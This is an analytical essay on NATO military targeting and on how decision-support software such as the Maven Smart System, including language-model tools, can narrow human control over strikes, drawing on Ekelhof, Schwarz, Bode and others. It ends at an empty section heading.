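# How joint human-machine decision chains can weaken human control in military targeting

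## How a military target is chosen and where people decide

Military targeting is how armed forces choose what to act against, match a means to each target and afterwards judge the result. A target may be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something that exists only on a computer network. A force can jam a radio station as well as destroy it. Intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and commanders work for weeks or months before a planned strike, and software now does or shapes a good part of that work. People and machines together form a decision chain, in which each decision limits the ones after it.

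The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argued that anyone who wants to know whether people control the use of force should study this process before the weapon. She attended targeting courses and war games and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, because in her view doctrine makes little sense without the experience of those who apply it. She used an edition of the doctrine that NATO replaced in November 2021. The current edition, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021), has the same six phases but divides some of the work between them differently. It is guidance, and member states depart from it. The United States, for example, attached ten reservations.

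### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The North Atlantic Council, where the member states' representatives sit, makes the first, political decisions. It approves the aims of an operation, the rules of engagement (when and how troops may use force) and the "target sets", which are broad categories such as air defences or military supplies. It also decides how much collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and civilian objects, commanders may accept. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads NATO's operations, passes these decisions to the commander of a joint task force. The targeting cycle begins at the level of this commander, who runs the campaign and has land, air, maritime and special-operations components underneath.

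In phase 1 the task force commander turns the political aims into measurable military objectives. The resulting targeting annex to the operation plan specifies who may validate targets, who may approve an attack, and the criteria for identifying a target. Ekelhof found that the political guidance is often broad and vague, which causes problems for everyone working on the later phases. She quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people absorbed in daily detail can slide into "blind target servicing".

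Phase 2 is target development. Analysts use the annex and the intelligence databases to build a folder on each possible target. A Target Validation Board then accepts or rejects the target. The task force commander chairs the board or delegates that role to a staff branch. Operations, intelligence and legal staff support the board. Accepted targets go onto the joint target list or, if special conditions apply to them, the restricted target list. Protected objects such as hospitals belong on a separate no-strike list.

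In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapon or other means would produce the desired effect on each listed target, and what else it would damage. They pass on their recommendations, including a draft of the joint prioritised target list. When the commander approves that list in phase 4, it becomes a formal order to the components to engage the targets on it. If a target is especially sensitive, or the expected harm exceeds what the task force commander may authorise, the Supreme Allied Commander or the Council has to decide. Each nation also keeps a veto over its own forces, so a national representative can withdraw that country's aircraft from a particular strike.

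In phase 5, the components receive their shares of the list, plan the missions and carry them out. According to Ekelhof, tactical planners repeat much of phases 1 to 4 in finer detail. NATO tells the people who carry out the attack to cancel or suspend it if the objective turns out not to be military, or if the expected harm would be excessive.

Phase 6 is assessment. Intelligence staff estimate the damage and, together with operations staff, advise the commander whether to strike again, try something else or take the target off the list. Their findings inform the next round of phase 1. The estimates can miss harm to civilians from an air strike, which may not be visible until someone examines the site on the ground. Although the phases are numbered, Ekelhof stresses that in practice they overlap and work can return to earlier phases.

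### The five functions of target development

Ekelhof focuses mostly on phase 2, which she divides into analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritisation. Intelligence staff carry out most of this phase, and she roughly estimates that they do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting.

Before choosing a target such as a radar or a bridge, analysts study how the enemy's air defences or supply network works as a whole and where it is weakest. A target that looks minor may matter because of what depends on it. Ekelhof's example is an oil refinery, where a strike on the wrong point could start a fire that endangers the population and permanently ruins the plant. Planning a better strike takes people who know refineries. Such a study can last many months, and governments are wary of studying a country this way when they are not in conflict with it. Forces may therefore run out of prepared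 targets within days or weeks of the start of fighting. The 2021 edition describes a partial remedy, a Centralised Targeting Capacity at RAF Molesworth in England that prepares target material in peacetime.

After studying the system, analysts examine individual objects within it. NATO's basic standard requires each object's identification, location, function, significance and description. In later stages, analysts add how the enemy might compensate for its loss and the precise data a weapon needs.

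Vetting means checking that this intelligence is correct, above all that the object has the function recorded in the folder. The 2021 edition dropped the term on the ground that vetting is a national responsibility, though one leftover mention remains in a sentence about target lists. It uses "quality control" instead, which intelligence staff coordinate at least one command level above the task force. The task has changed less than the name, and "vetting" is still more widely understood.

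During validation, the board checks whether a vetted target serves the commander's objectives and whether forces may lawfully strike it. The board also considers political and cultural sensitivities, the likely collateral damage and the consequences of not striking. Vetting and validation overlap, because NATO also expects validation to cover the accuracy and credibility of the sources. In practice, the board relies on the intelligence staff's summary to assess the sources.

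A component nominates a validated target by asking the commander to approve it for action. Nominated targets are then prioritised, or ranked against one another, because aircraft, munitions and surveillance are scarce. Working groups review the candidates several times before a coordination board presents them to the commander, who can approve, reject or suspend each one. Ekelhof places all of this in phase 2, but in the current doctrine phase 2 ends with validation, and the ranked list is approved only in phase 4.

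### Estimating collateral damage

NATO has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage and normally uses the American one. Certified analysts look at the target's location and surroundings, then model how the harm would change with a different weapon, method of attack or time of day. The estimate also determines whether the task force commander may approve the strike or must refer it to a higher authority.

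Even when the estimated civilian harm is within the permitted level, the commander has to judge whether it would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. NATO describes the estimation method as "intended to aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". It covers only physical effects, and the alliance has no agreed method for side effects in computer networks or on people's attitudes.

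### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Everything described so far assumes time to plan. Deliberate targeting covers validated targets that planners expect to find, which forces attack either at a scheduled time or "on call", when the targets appear. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge, or that forces locate, too late to include in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these already have a folder, but others are completely unexpected, and staff must develop, validate and prioritise them on the spot. On-call targets involve both methods, since staff plan the attack deliberately and normally carry it out dynamically.

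For dynamic targeting forces use a shorter sequence, known by its initials as F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

- **Find:** sensors or patrols detect something that may deserve attention.
- **Fix:** staff identify it, establish its exact position and work out how long the opportunity will last.
- **Track:** surveillance follows it, so that nobody loses or confuses it, and records the movements of civilians nearby.
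- **Target:** staff choose the weapon, check the rules of engagement and the collateral damage limits, and obtain final approval.
- **Engage:** the force attacks, and keeps watching while it does.
- **Assess:** analysts judge the result and whether a second attack is necessary.

NATO now adds an "exploit" step before "assess", for opportunities that the strike creates. Ekelhof treats the sequence as the ordinary course of any mission in phase 5. The debate about autonomous weapons has concentrated on this part of the cycle.

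### A radio relay station, decision by decision

An invented case shows how the decisions accumulate. An army has invaded a NATO member and operates a radio relay station on a hill outside a small town. The station consists of a mast, an equipment hut and a generator, and it passes radar data to missile batteries further back. A farmhouse stands below the hill, beside a road. The mast carried the town's mobile-phone traffic before the invasion.

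1. The North Atlantic Council approves enemy air defences as a target set.
2. The task force commander sets an objective: for the first two nights of the air campaign, the batteries must receive no radar data.
3. An analyst studying the air-defence network picks out the relay as the link whose loss would cut off the most batteries.
4. A second analyst, completing the folder, concludes that the mast now carries only military traffic.
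5. Reviewers at a higher headquarters accept that conclusion.
6. The validation board, after hearing its legal adviser, puts the relay on the joint target list.
7. The air component nominates it for attack.
8. A weapons specialist recommends a small guided bomb on the equipment hut, which would silence the relay and leave the mast standing.
9. A collateral damage analyst finds the farmhouse outside the expected blast, notes the daytime traffic on the road and recommends an attack after midnight.
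10. The task force commander approves the relay as part of the prioritised list.
11. The representative of the country whose aircraft will fly raises no objection.
12. A planner at the air component settles the aircraft, the hour and the direction of approach.
13. On the night, an intelligence officer watching drone video confirms that the site matches the folder and that nobody is near it.
14. The officer who holds the authority to approve the attack gives clearance.
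15. The pilot releases the bomb.

That makes fifteen human decisions up to the strike, and an assessment analyst will add a sixteenth by judging whether the relay has gone silent. Twelve of the fifteen come before the aircraft takes off, and only the last three concern the hill as it is that night. This timing is more informative than the total, which would be well above fifteen if the work of the boards and planners were split into smaller steps. Decision 4 matters a great deal because a mast that still served the town's telephones would be a "dual-use" object and would need a much harder look at the harm to civilians. An analyst at a desk makes that decision, perhaps weeks earlier, and the pilot can see the hut but cannot see the phone traffic.

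If the invader instead replaces the station with a truck-mounted relay, and a drone spots the truck on the road at noon, the campaign's objective and rules still apply. But most of decisions 3 to 14 must now be made before the truck drives off.

### Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and human control

Software can play a part in almost any decision on that list. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Ekelhof describes two simple tools that armed forces already used when she wrote: the Capability Analysis Tool, which estimates how effective a given weapon would be, and DCiDE, which estimates collateral damage. They belong to decisions 8 and 9. A program that searched the whole air-defence network and proposed the relay as its weakest link would belong to decision 3.

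An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. To attack the relay, a commander might launch a munition that circles over the hills, searches for a certain radio signal and dives on its source. Nobody would then make decisions 13 to 15 about that particular mast. Weapons with this ability have defended against incoming missiles for decades. The American Phalanx gun on ships and the Patriot battery on land can both run automatically from search to engagement. Ekelhof leaves such defensive systems out of her analysis because self-defence allows no elaborate targeting process. Her term "autonomous technologies" covers all software used in targeting, including simple calculators, so it is far broader than "autonomous weapon".

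People often classify these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop". With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person authorises it. With a human *on* the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the machine attacks and nobody can intervene. These labels usually describe only the final step, so the bombing of the relay would count as "in the loop" even if software had produced the answers to decisions 3, 4, 8 and 9 and people had approved them with little scrutiny.

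The phrase "meaningful human control" reflects dissatisfaction with merely formal approval. Article 36, a British campaigning organisation named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, brought it into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It means that human involvement in the use of force must be informed and effective. Someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the attack. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, instead requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The level can vary with the weapon and the circumstances, and people can exercise judgment when deciding to deploy a system as well as when supervising each attack. Critics see this flexibility as a loophole, while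 defenders answer that a missile-defence gun and a bomber cannot sensibly meet one fixed standard.

Neither phrase has an agreed meaning, and Ekelhof points out that states also disagree about whether people should control the weapon, its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, or each individual attack. In the relay case, control over the individual attack would lie in decisions 14 and 15. Control over target selection is harder to place, because the analyst in decision 3, the board in decision 6 and the commander in decision 10 could each be said to have selected the relay, and none of them operated a weapon.

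## The argument that control belongs to the whole targeting chain

If several people can be said to have selected the relay, and none of them operated a weapon, then control over target selection cannot lie wholly with whoever fires. Ekelhof built her 2018 argument on this observation. It has four premises:

1. People make critical decisions in every phase of the targeting cycle, including phases in which nobody has yet considered a weapon.
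2. New technology redistributes people's tasks and creates new ones. It does not simply take a person's place.
3. People and machines therefore form a chain, in which a decision at one link almost always affects or limits the decisions at others.
4. These changes can increase human control as well as reduce it.

She concludes that people risk losing control if armed forces adopt the technology without redesigning how they make decisions.

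The claim about critical decisions has the best support, because anyone can check it against doctrine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, introduced the term "critical functions" in 2016 and applied it to the weapon itself. Ekelhof objects that people make critical judgments long before anyone uses a weapon. Planners consider collateral damage in phases 1, 2, 3 and 5, and target selection begins when the North Atlantic Council approves broad target sets. A program that filters an analyst's data may therefore matter as much as one that steers a missile. However, she offers no way to weigh these decisions against each other, and they are clearly not equally important.

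Her example of redistributed work is the drone. A Predator carries no pilot, but it may need up to 168 people to stay in the air for 24 hours. That figure shows that the work moved, but it includes mechanics and launch crews, who decide nothing about targets. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video, is a better example. At the time, each video feed occupied at least three technicians, and analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. Software can take over the counting, but then people have to choose its labels, such as "combatant" or "hostile intent", and notice when a label is wrong. Pfaff (2026) similarly argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI redistributes cognition among people, data, models, interfaces and institutions, and that armed forces should evaluate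 the whole arrangement by how well it fits the environment in which they use it.

Ekelhof asserts, more than she demonstrates, that the decisions are linked. The relay strike makes this plausible, because once an analyst has recorded the mast as purely military, everyone afterwards weighs the harm to the town on that basis. That example involves no software, so the premise holds for purely human chains too. Software adds steps in which a program sorts the data before anyone sees them.

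Programs might give commanders more control by helping them understand the situation better, for example by finding dependencies in an enemy's network that analysts miss or by simulating the effects of a strike many times. Ekelhof thinks that whether commanders gain or lose control depends on changes to the military mindset, to military structures and above all to decision-making. This makes her conclusion hard to refute, because whenever control fails, a defender can say that the armed force did not redesign its decisions thoroughly enough. She does not specify what a loss of control would look like at a particular link in the chain, which one needs to know to test the argument.

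### What her evidence covers

Ekelhof had unusual access to military practitioners. Her interviewees included targeting specialists, intelligence officers, weapons planners, lawyers and commanders of several nationalities. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research, and the defence ministry cleared the information for release. Most of the interviewees remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot check much of what they told her. They did complain to her about incompatible software and a shortage of prepared targets, which is some evidence that they weren't making their work sound more orderly than it is.

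The limits of scope matter more. She describes NATO practice and mostly American projects, and leaves out China and Russia because she lacked reliable sources. She concentrates on deliberate targeting. She believes much of the argument also applies to dynamic targeting, but she doesn't address the special problems that arise there. She also leaves out defensive weapons such as the Phalanx gun. Her evidence is therefore strongest where people have time to think, and she has least to offer on the situations that armed forces have automated most. Her account of AI is also largely a forecast, because when she wrote, Maven had barely begun and no military program yet analyzed a whole target system.

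### The pilot who bombs through cloud

In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not necessarily reflect the organisation's position, Ekelhof follows one air strike to see what the pilot contributes. She put the vignette together mainly from interviews and presents it as a routine mission.

An F-16 with a pilot on board is to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. It carries JDAMs (Joint Direct Attack Munitions), bombs that steer themselves to given coordinates by satellite navigation. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons and the weather forecast. A collateral damage estimate puts the risk as low, provided that the attack follows certain precautions. The mission then goes through the usual six steps:

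- **Find:** the pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, following coordinates programmed in advance.
- **Fix:** the pilot cannot see the compound and relies on the aircraft, the bomb's guidance system and the validation at headquarters.
- **Track:** there is little to do, because a compound does not move.
- **Target:** intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already vetted and validated the compound. The pilot loads the coordinates and the course, angle and speed of impact. Since the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, superiors may allow the pilot to attack without asking for approval in flight.
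- **Engage:** the bomb's computer suggests the best moment, the pilot presses the release switch, and the bomb guides itself to the coordinates.
- **Assess:** the pilot can often report little more than a hit. Others have to find out what the bomb did.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful. Decisions 13 and 14 of the relay strike are absent here, and decision 15 follows a computer's prompt.

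Does this pilot exercise meaningful human control? Under Article 36's standard, it is not enough to press a button because a computer suggests doing so. But the pilot knows what the target is and expects a particular weapon to have a particular effect on it. The ICRC post treats this as probably the wrong question. Ekelhof would ask instead how the military organisation can ensure control over its critical decisions. She calls the actual arrangement "distributed control", because many individuals, and sometimes technologies, exercise control in different phases. Meaningful human control could still serve as a threshold for what is acceptable, but it would have to apply to the whole arrangement.

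Governments and campaigners often speak of *maintaining* human control, as if the person who releases the weapon had always had it. The case refutes that assumption, because the pilot drops a bomb without seeing the target or judging whether the strike is lawful, and no AI is involved. An uninformed final operator is therefore not in itself evidence that new technology has taken control away. Someone could still insist on informed judgment at the moment of release and conclude that air forces have fallen short of it for decades.

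It is also an easy case, because the compound is a fixed military target, few civilians are at risk, and the staff had time to study it. Humans can keep control even when the pilot is uninformed, provided that informed people decided earlier and nothing important has changed since. But Ekelhof does not mention anyone watching the compound during the flight. If a family took shelter there that evening, the pilot would not know. In dynamic missions, pilots may know even less, because superiors pass on only what is necessary for an effective attack, and a pilot may not learn what kind of target it is. The staff also have less time to study the target. Ekelhof accepts that the pilot's part in ensuring a lawful attack may be very different in such missions, but she does not explain how.

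### Whether control in planning is enough

The Dutch government has defended a related position, the "wider loop", which holds that commanders control an autonomous weapon through the decisions they make in planning, before its launch. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Ekelhof in connection with this view and reject it as too permissive. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons.

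They argue that planning does little for targets of opportunity, which nobody knew about when the plan was made. The weapon would also act without human restraint after launch. A state must take care to spare civilians throughout an attack, and it cannot do so if its agents can no longer influence what happens. The problem is worst with munitions that circle for long periods in search of a target, since the conditions that justified the launch may have changed by the time of the attack. The ICRC itself made a similar criticism of the wider loop in 2019.

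Amoroso and Tamburrini base their proposal on the purposes of human control, which must catch malfunctions before they harm civilians, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. As a rule, they would require a person to choose the target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions. They make an exception for deliberate targeting, where a program may select the target if a person approves it before the attack, because people already made the real decision in planning. The person approving the target only has to confirm that no change on the battlefield affects whether the strike is lawful.

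The F-16 pilot could not give that confirmation through cloud. The proposal concerns autonomous weapons, so the flight would not have violated it, but the flight lacked the confirmation it describes.

I think the objection defeats the wider loop but only restricts Ekelhof's view.

If critical decisions occur in every phase, the last phase counts too, and she never claims that good planning makes up for a lack of control there. At least one of the people who share control must be able to respond to what happens after launch. Careful planning can't provide that ability when a munition circles over a town for hours.

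### How a technical system can narrow judgment

Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on a person who can refuse at the end of the targeting chain. The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that this person can still judge freely. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that a tool changes its user's purposes and reasoning, and that people and AI systems form a network in which the decisions of each affect the others. This is close to Ekelhof's premise about linked decisions, but Schwarz draws a more pessimistic conclusion from it.

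In Schwarz's account, to act as moral agents, people must see themselves as responsible, know enough to foresee the possible consequences, and reach the decision by their own reasoning. AI-supported targeting undermines these conditions. People working with computers tend to slip into quick, automatic reasoning. They also cannot tell why a program classified an object as it did. Schwarz cites a demonstration in which an image classifier distinguished wolves from dogs by the background, because the wolves tended to appear on snow. Users of a system built for speed are also under pressure to act before they have deliberated.

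She compares an opaque program with a human superior. An officer who receives a questionable order usually knows something of the commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and can consider them when deciding whether to object. The officer has no such knowledge of the program.

Schwarz argues mostly from theory, with illustrations from driverless cars and share trading, so the size of these effects still has to be measured. Part of her argument also applies to chains without AI, since the F-16 pilot trusts superiors whose reasons he or she may never have heard. Schwarz concedes that training and long experience could help, but frequent software updates may change a system before its users have a reliable understanding of it. If she is even partly right, the number of people who approve a strike is a poor measure of how much control they have.

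### Distributed control, or nobody in control

These objections suggest that the phrase "distributed control" may hide a lack of control. The pilot trusts the validation board, which relies on a summary from the intelligence staff. The analyst who wrote the target folder expects reviewers to catch any mistakes, and perhaps expects the pilot to turn back if something looks wrong. All of them may do their jobs conscientiously while nobody is in a position to discover that a family has moved into the compound.

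Defenders can reply that no single person could control a modern strike. Nobody knows the enemy's network, the effects of the bomb, the law and the state of the site at the time of the strike equally well, so armed forces divide the work. Ekelhof adds that this division gives several people a chance to stop a mistake. The commander also still has authority, because he or she can remove any target from the list.

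The argument that control belongs to the whole targeting chain is a good answer to anyone who demands a single controller, but it does not show that a particular chain is under control. It describes a chain in which everyone checks just as well as one in which everyone assumes that somebody else has checked. Ekelhof herself warns that a process with so many people, organisations and languages is prone to error. Anyone who claims that control is distributed therefore has to show who could discover each problem that would make the strike wrong, and act on it.

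### Bode's account of distributed agency

Ekelhof follows control from one person to the next along the chain, while Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, looks more closely at the interaction between person and machine at each point. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Bode defines human agency as the ability to make choices and act. She argues that agency becomes distributed when people work with AI, meaning that it arises from their interaction and can't be understood by studying the person and the machine separately.

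She criticizes a common method of dividing work, in which planners list what people do better and what machines do better and assign tasks accordingly. The method assumes that both have fixed strengths that can simply be added together. But dividing the work this way creates new weaknesses. For instance, people who only monitor a machine find it hard to stay vigilant.

Bode places human-machine working arrangements on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that favour the machine. A decision-support system may only collect and present data, or it may predict events or recommend a course of action. She proposes that armed forces map their own practices along this spectrum and decide where the balance is acceptable. Favouring the machine may be less of a problem in data processing than in target nomination.

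The spectrum is hard to use as a measure. Bode argues that agency lies in the relation between people and machines, and she doubts that there is a separate "machine agency" because people design the machines. Yet she also writes of a balance that tilts towards the machine, and she gives no procedure for placing a given practice on the spectrum. The spectrum is more useful as a reason to examine each interaction.

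Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, also used open sources to study air defence systems, loitering munitions and decision-support systems. She concludes that decades of designing and using such systems have made a reduced form of human control seem appropriate, although no government deliberately chose that standard. Ekelhof uses routine practice, as in the F-16 case, to show that the debate has an unrealistic picture of control. If Bode is right, that practice is partly the result of earlier concessions to machines, so evidence of what armed forces do now cannot establish what they ought to accept.

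Bode also asks governments to specify what the people in the process are there to do, such as correct the system's errors, act as a fail-safe, slow the process down, preserve accountability or protect human dignity. She wants each goal assigned to specific people or groups over the whole life of a system, from development onwards. The chain then extends beyond the targeting cycle to include, for example, a developer who chose the training data years earlier. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, by Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, also considers human agency across this life cycle. Later work is more practical. At UN discussions in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) presented human agency as an under-recognised dimension of judgment and control and made proposals for the stages of deployment and use. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze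 and Bode, 2026) provides a toolkit of best practices for policymakers, developers and users.

### Four conditions at each link

According to Schwarz's summary, lists of what makes human control meaningful usually include adequate information about the target, the system and the context, as well as training and a chance to intervene in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that certain powers must belong to people alone. Such lists mostly concern the operator of a weapon. Applied to everyone in Ekelhof's chain, they lead to a test of whether the person at each link has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, though none of these authors puts it in quite this form.

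- **Information:** the person can learn the facts on which the decision depends, including facts that count against it.
- **Time:** the person can examine those facts before the decision takes effect.
- **Competence:** the person understands both the subject and any software involved, including the ways in which it tends to fail.
- **Authority:** the person may stop or change the decision, or refer it to someone who can, and has a working means of doing so.

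A person must meet all four conditions at once. A pilot with full authority but no information cannot correct a mistake, and neither can an analyst who sees the mistake but cannot reach anyone with authority. If one person falls short, the chain may still be under control, because someone else may cover the same fact. The chain passes if, for every fact that would make the strike wrong, at least one person meets all four conditions for that fact.

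The four conditions are matters of degree, and the test does not specify how many minutes or how much training is enough. The test also concerns what people are able to do, so someone who meets all four may still approve a target without looking, or knowingly approve an unlawful one.

Applied to the F-16 strike, with some assumptions about the staff work that Ekelhof leaves in the background, the test gives these results:

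| Person | Information | Time | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who vets the target | The intelligence on the compound | Ample, before the mission | Trained in intelligence | Can report that the folder is wrong |
| Validation board | Mainly the staff's summary | Enough to ask questions | Has legal and operational advice | Can reject the target |
| Pilot | The briefing, but no view of the compound | The duration of the flight | Trained to fly and deliver the weapon | Can withhold the bomb |

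Suppose the compound was never military. The analyst could discover and report this, and the board could then reject the target, so the chain is under control in that respect. Now suppose the family arrives after the last intelligence update. The pilot could still withhold the bomb but does not know the family is there, and the analyst and the board finished their work before the aircraft took off. Nobody meets all four conditions unless headquarters keeps a sensor on the compound and can reach the pilot by radio.

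Finally, suppose that a program identified the compound as military, and that the analyst sees only its conclusion and a confidence score. The pilot has the same briefing and presses the same switch, so an observer in the cockpit would notice no difference. But the analyst can no longer examine the intelligence behind the identification, and the board's summary relies on the program's conclusion. The chain has therefore lost the check that made the pilot's ignorance tolerable.

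## How earlier choices and machine filtering narrow later decisions

An analyst who sees only a program's conclusion and a confidence score is missing information that was lost in two stages. Before the operation, people decided what the program could recognise and how strong the evidence had to be before it alerted anyone. During the operation, the program applies those decisions to more data than anyone could read and passes on a small part of it. People later in the decision chain can question only the objects that the program passes on.

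The Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software, is a good case study of both stages because journalists and researchers have described it in unusual detail.

### From labelled video to targeting software

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, traces the project to a demonstration that impressed the Pentagon's leaders. For $120,000, a startup had trained a model to put a white dot on drone video whenever a particular object appeared. The project officially began in April 2017 under Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel. By the end of that year, his team had installed algorithms in Somalia, where special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. The troops later found them somewhat useful, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes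 whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections in that period were wrong.

Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, recount that Cukor wanted more than labels and imagined a digital map on which a user could click on a dot, take its coordinates and attack it. Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources, instead built the map that became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested it for targeting from 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used the system to find Russian equipment and told the Ukrainians where it was. According to Kraus, the corps passed on 267 possible targets on its busiest day.

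NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. In March 2026 the US deputy secretary of defense decided to make it a permanent programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. By then the United States was using it in the war against Iran, where it helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

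### Choices that people make before the operation

The table shows who would normally make the choices that matter most. Public accounts of Maven confirm the role of labellers and contractors, but don't reveal who sets the system's alert thresholds or whether it stores collateral damage limits as settings.

| Choice | Who normally makes it | Effect on later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| List of categories | Programme office and developers | An object outside the list gets no label or a misleading one |
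| Labels on training images | Data labellers employed by a contractor | The model reproduces their mistakes |
| Which models to install | Programme office and the contractor that integrates the system | Users inherit the strengths and gaps of those models |
| Alert threshold | Developer, perhaps with adjustments by the unit | Reviewers don't see detections that score lower |
| Ranking rule | Developer, ideally following the commander's priorities | Low-ranked options get little attention |
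| Collateral damage limit | Political authorities and commanders; staff enter the figure | Targets above the limit go to a higher authority or disappear from view |

The categories come first because an object-recognition model can assign only the labels it was trained on. In the relay strike, suppose the list includes "military communications mast" but has no label for a mast that also carries a town's telephone traffic. The program labels the mast a military communications mast. An analyst checking the image will see a mast inside the box and may never ask whether it also carries the town's calls, the question on which decision 4 depended.

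Labellers then mark up the images the model learns from. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, says that its algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling". It hired Scale AI to label data in July 2024, and a five-year-old startup, Enabled Intelligence, won the much larger successor contract, which can run for seven years (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). A labeller who can't tell a fuel tanker from a water tanker in a blurred image may have to choose one anyway. The model will learn from that guess, and the officer who approves a strike years later will probably not know about it.

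Sometimes people discover the gaps and repair them quickly. Manson told Bateman that in early 2022 Maven's models were unprepared for Ukraine, snow and tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had their technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv. The failure was easy to notice because the software was missing tanks in a column that was on the news. An early choice can therefore be reversed, at least when the failure is obvious and the companies respond quickly.

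*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors organised such revisions. They developed and tested the software in 90-day cycles that ended in military exercises. A contractor, ECS Federal, recruited companies to supply algorithms and later dropped some of them, so it helped decide what the soldiers' software could detect. Engineers sat next to the soldiers and collected complaints. The soldiers could also choose which algorithms to run, and they switched some off when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. This is good evidence that users don't simply inherit whatever a developer made. But false alarms are easier to notice than omissions, because the software draws a box on the screen around a false detection and leaves a missed object unmarked.

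A detection model scores each possible object and alerts the user only if the score reaches a set threshold. A higher threshold gives reviewers fewer false alarms but hides more real targets from them. The right balance depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is a military and moral question rather than a technical one. A developer who chooses the default threshold during testing makes that judgment for every user who doesn't change it.

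Ranking rules contain similar judgments. CSIS reports that Maven can propose and rank aircraft or other weapons for a strike, and that users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Someone has to decide how much delay to accept to save fuel. A ranking also leaves out any fact that nobody has entered. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes a hypothetical enemy commander whom forces may lawfully attack but who is in secret talks about a ceasefire. If only a few diplomats know about the talks, no data feed contains them, and a program that ranked targets by military value would put him near the top. The article cites British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces *could* strike and a policy adviser considers whether they *should*. Software can't rank targets by whether forces should strike them unless someone has entered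 the relevant facts.

Commanders and political leaders set collateral damage limits openly, unlike the other choices, but the difficulty is in how the software applies them. If a program removed targets above the task force commander's limit from the list, nobody would refer them to the higher authority, which would never learn that there was a decision to make. If the program marked targets below the limit in green, it would look as if someone had already weighed the harm against the military advantage.

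### From a detection to a proposed strike

Once the system is running, its users work with what these choices have left them. CSIS and Probasco describe roughly the following sequence:

1. **Collection.** The system gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024.
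2. **Detection.** Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each potential target.
3. **Review.** An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
4. **Pairing.** The user selects a target, and the program proposes and ranks the available means of striking it.
5. **Approval.** The request goes through the chain of command.
6. **Strike and assessment.** The user sends the order, watches the result through the same sensors and stores the damage assessment.

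People make real decisions in steps 3 to 5, but each decision concerns fewer possibilities than the one before, and step 2 removes many of them before anyone looks at them. Probasco explains that the system also restricts data and adapts its display to each user's role and security clearance. Armed forces need this to share the system with allies, but it means that two officers discussing the same target may see different evidence without realising it.

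Large language models add another layer of selection. Maven has used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. CSIS lists tools that answer questions about uploaded documents and assistants that draw on an organisation's own information. A former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA told Manson that such models can absorb thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026) also cites an NGA official who credited computer vision with raising the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and language models with raising it to 5,000. These are one official's figures for capacity, and they do not measure how many of the targets were correct.

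Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran war differ somewhat. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several sources who said that tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Manson told Bateman that the language models sped up the steps that lead to a quick decision, but did not find targets through computer vision. Both accounts can be right if other models detected the objects and Claude selected among the detections and reports. That selection is still filtering, and it may be harder to check than detection. An analyst can check a detected object by comparing the yellow box with the picture inside it, but checking a summary of 3,000 detections would mean going back through them, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

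### Ten thousand objects

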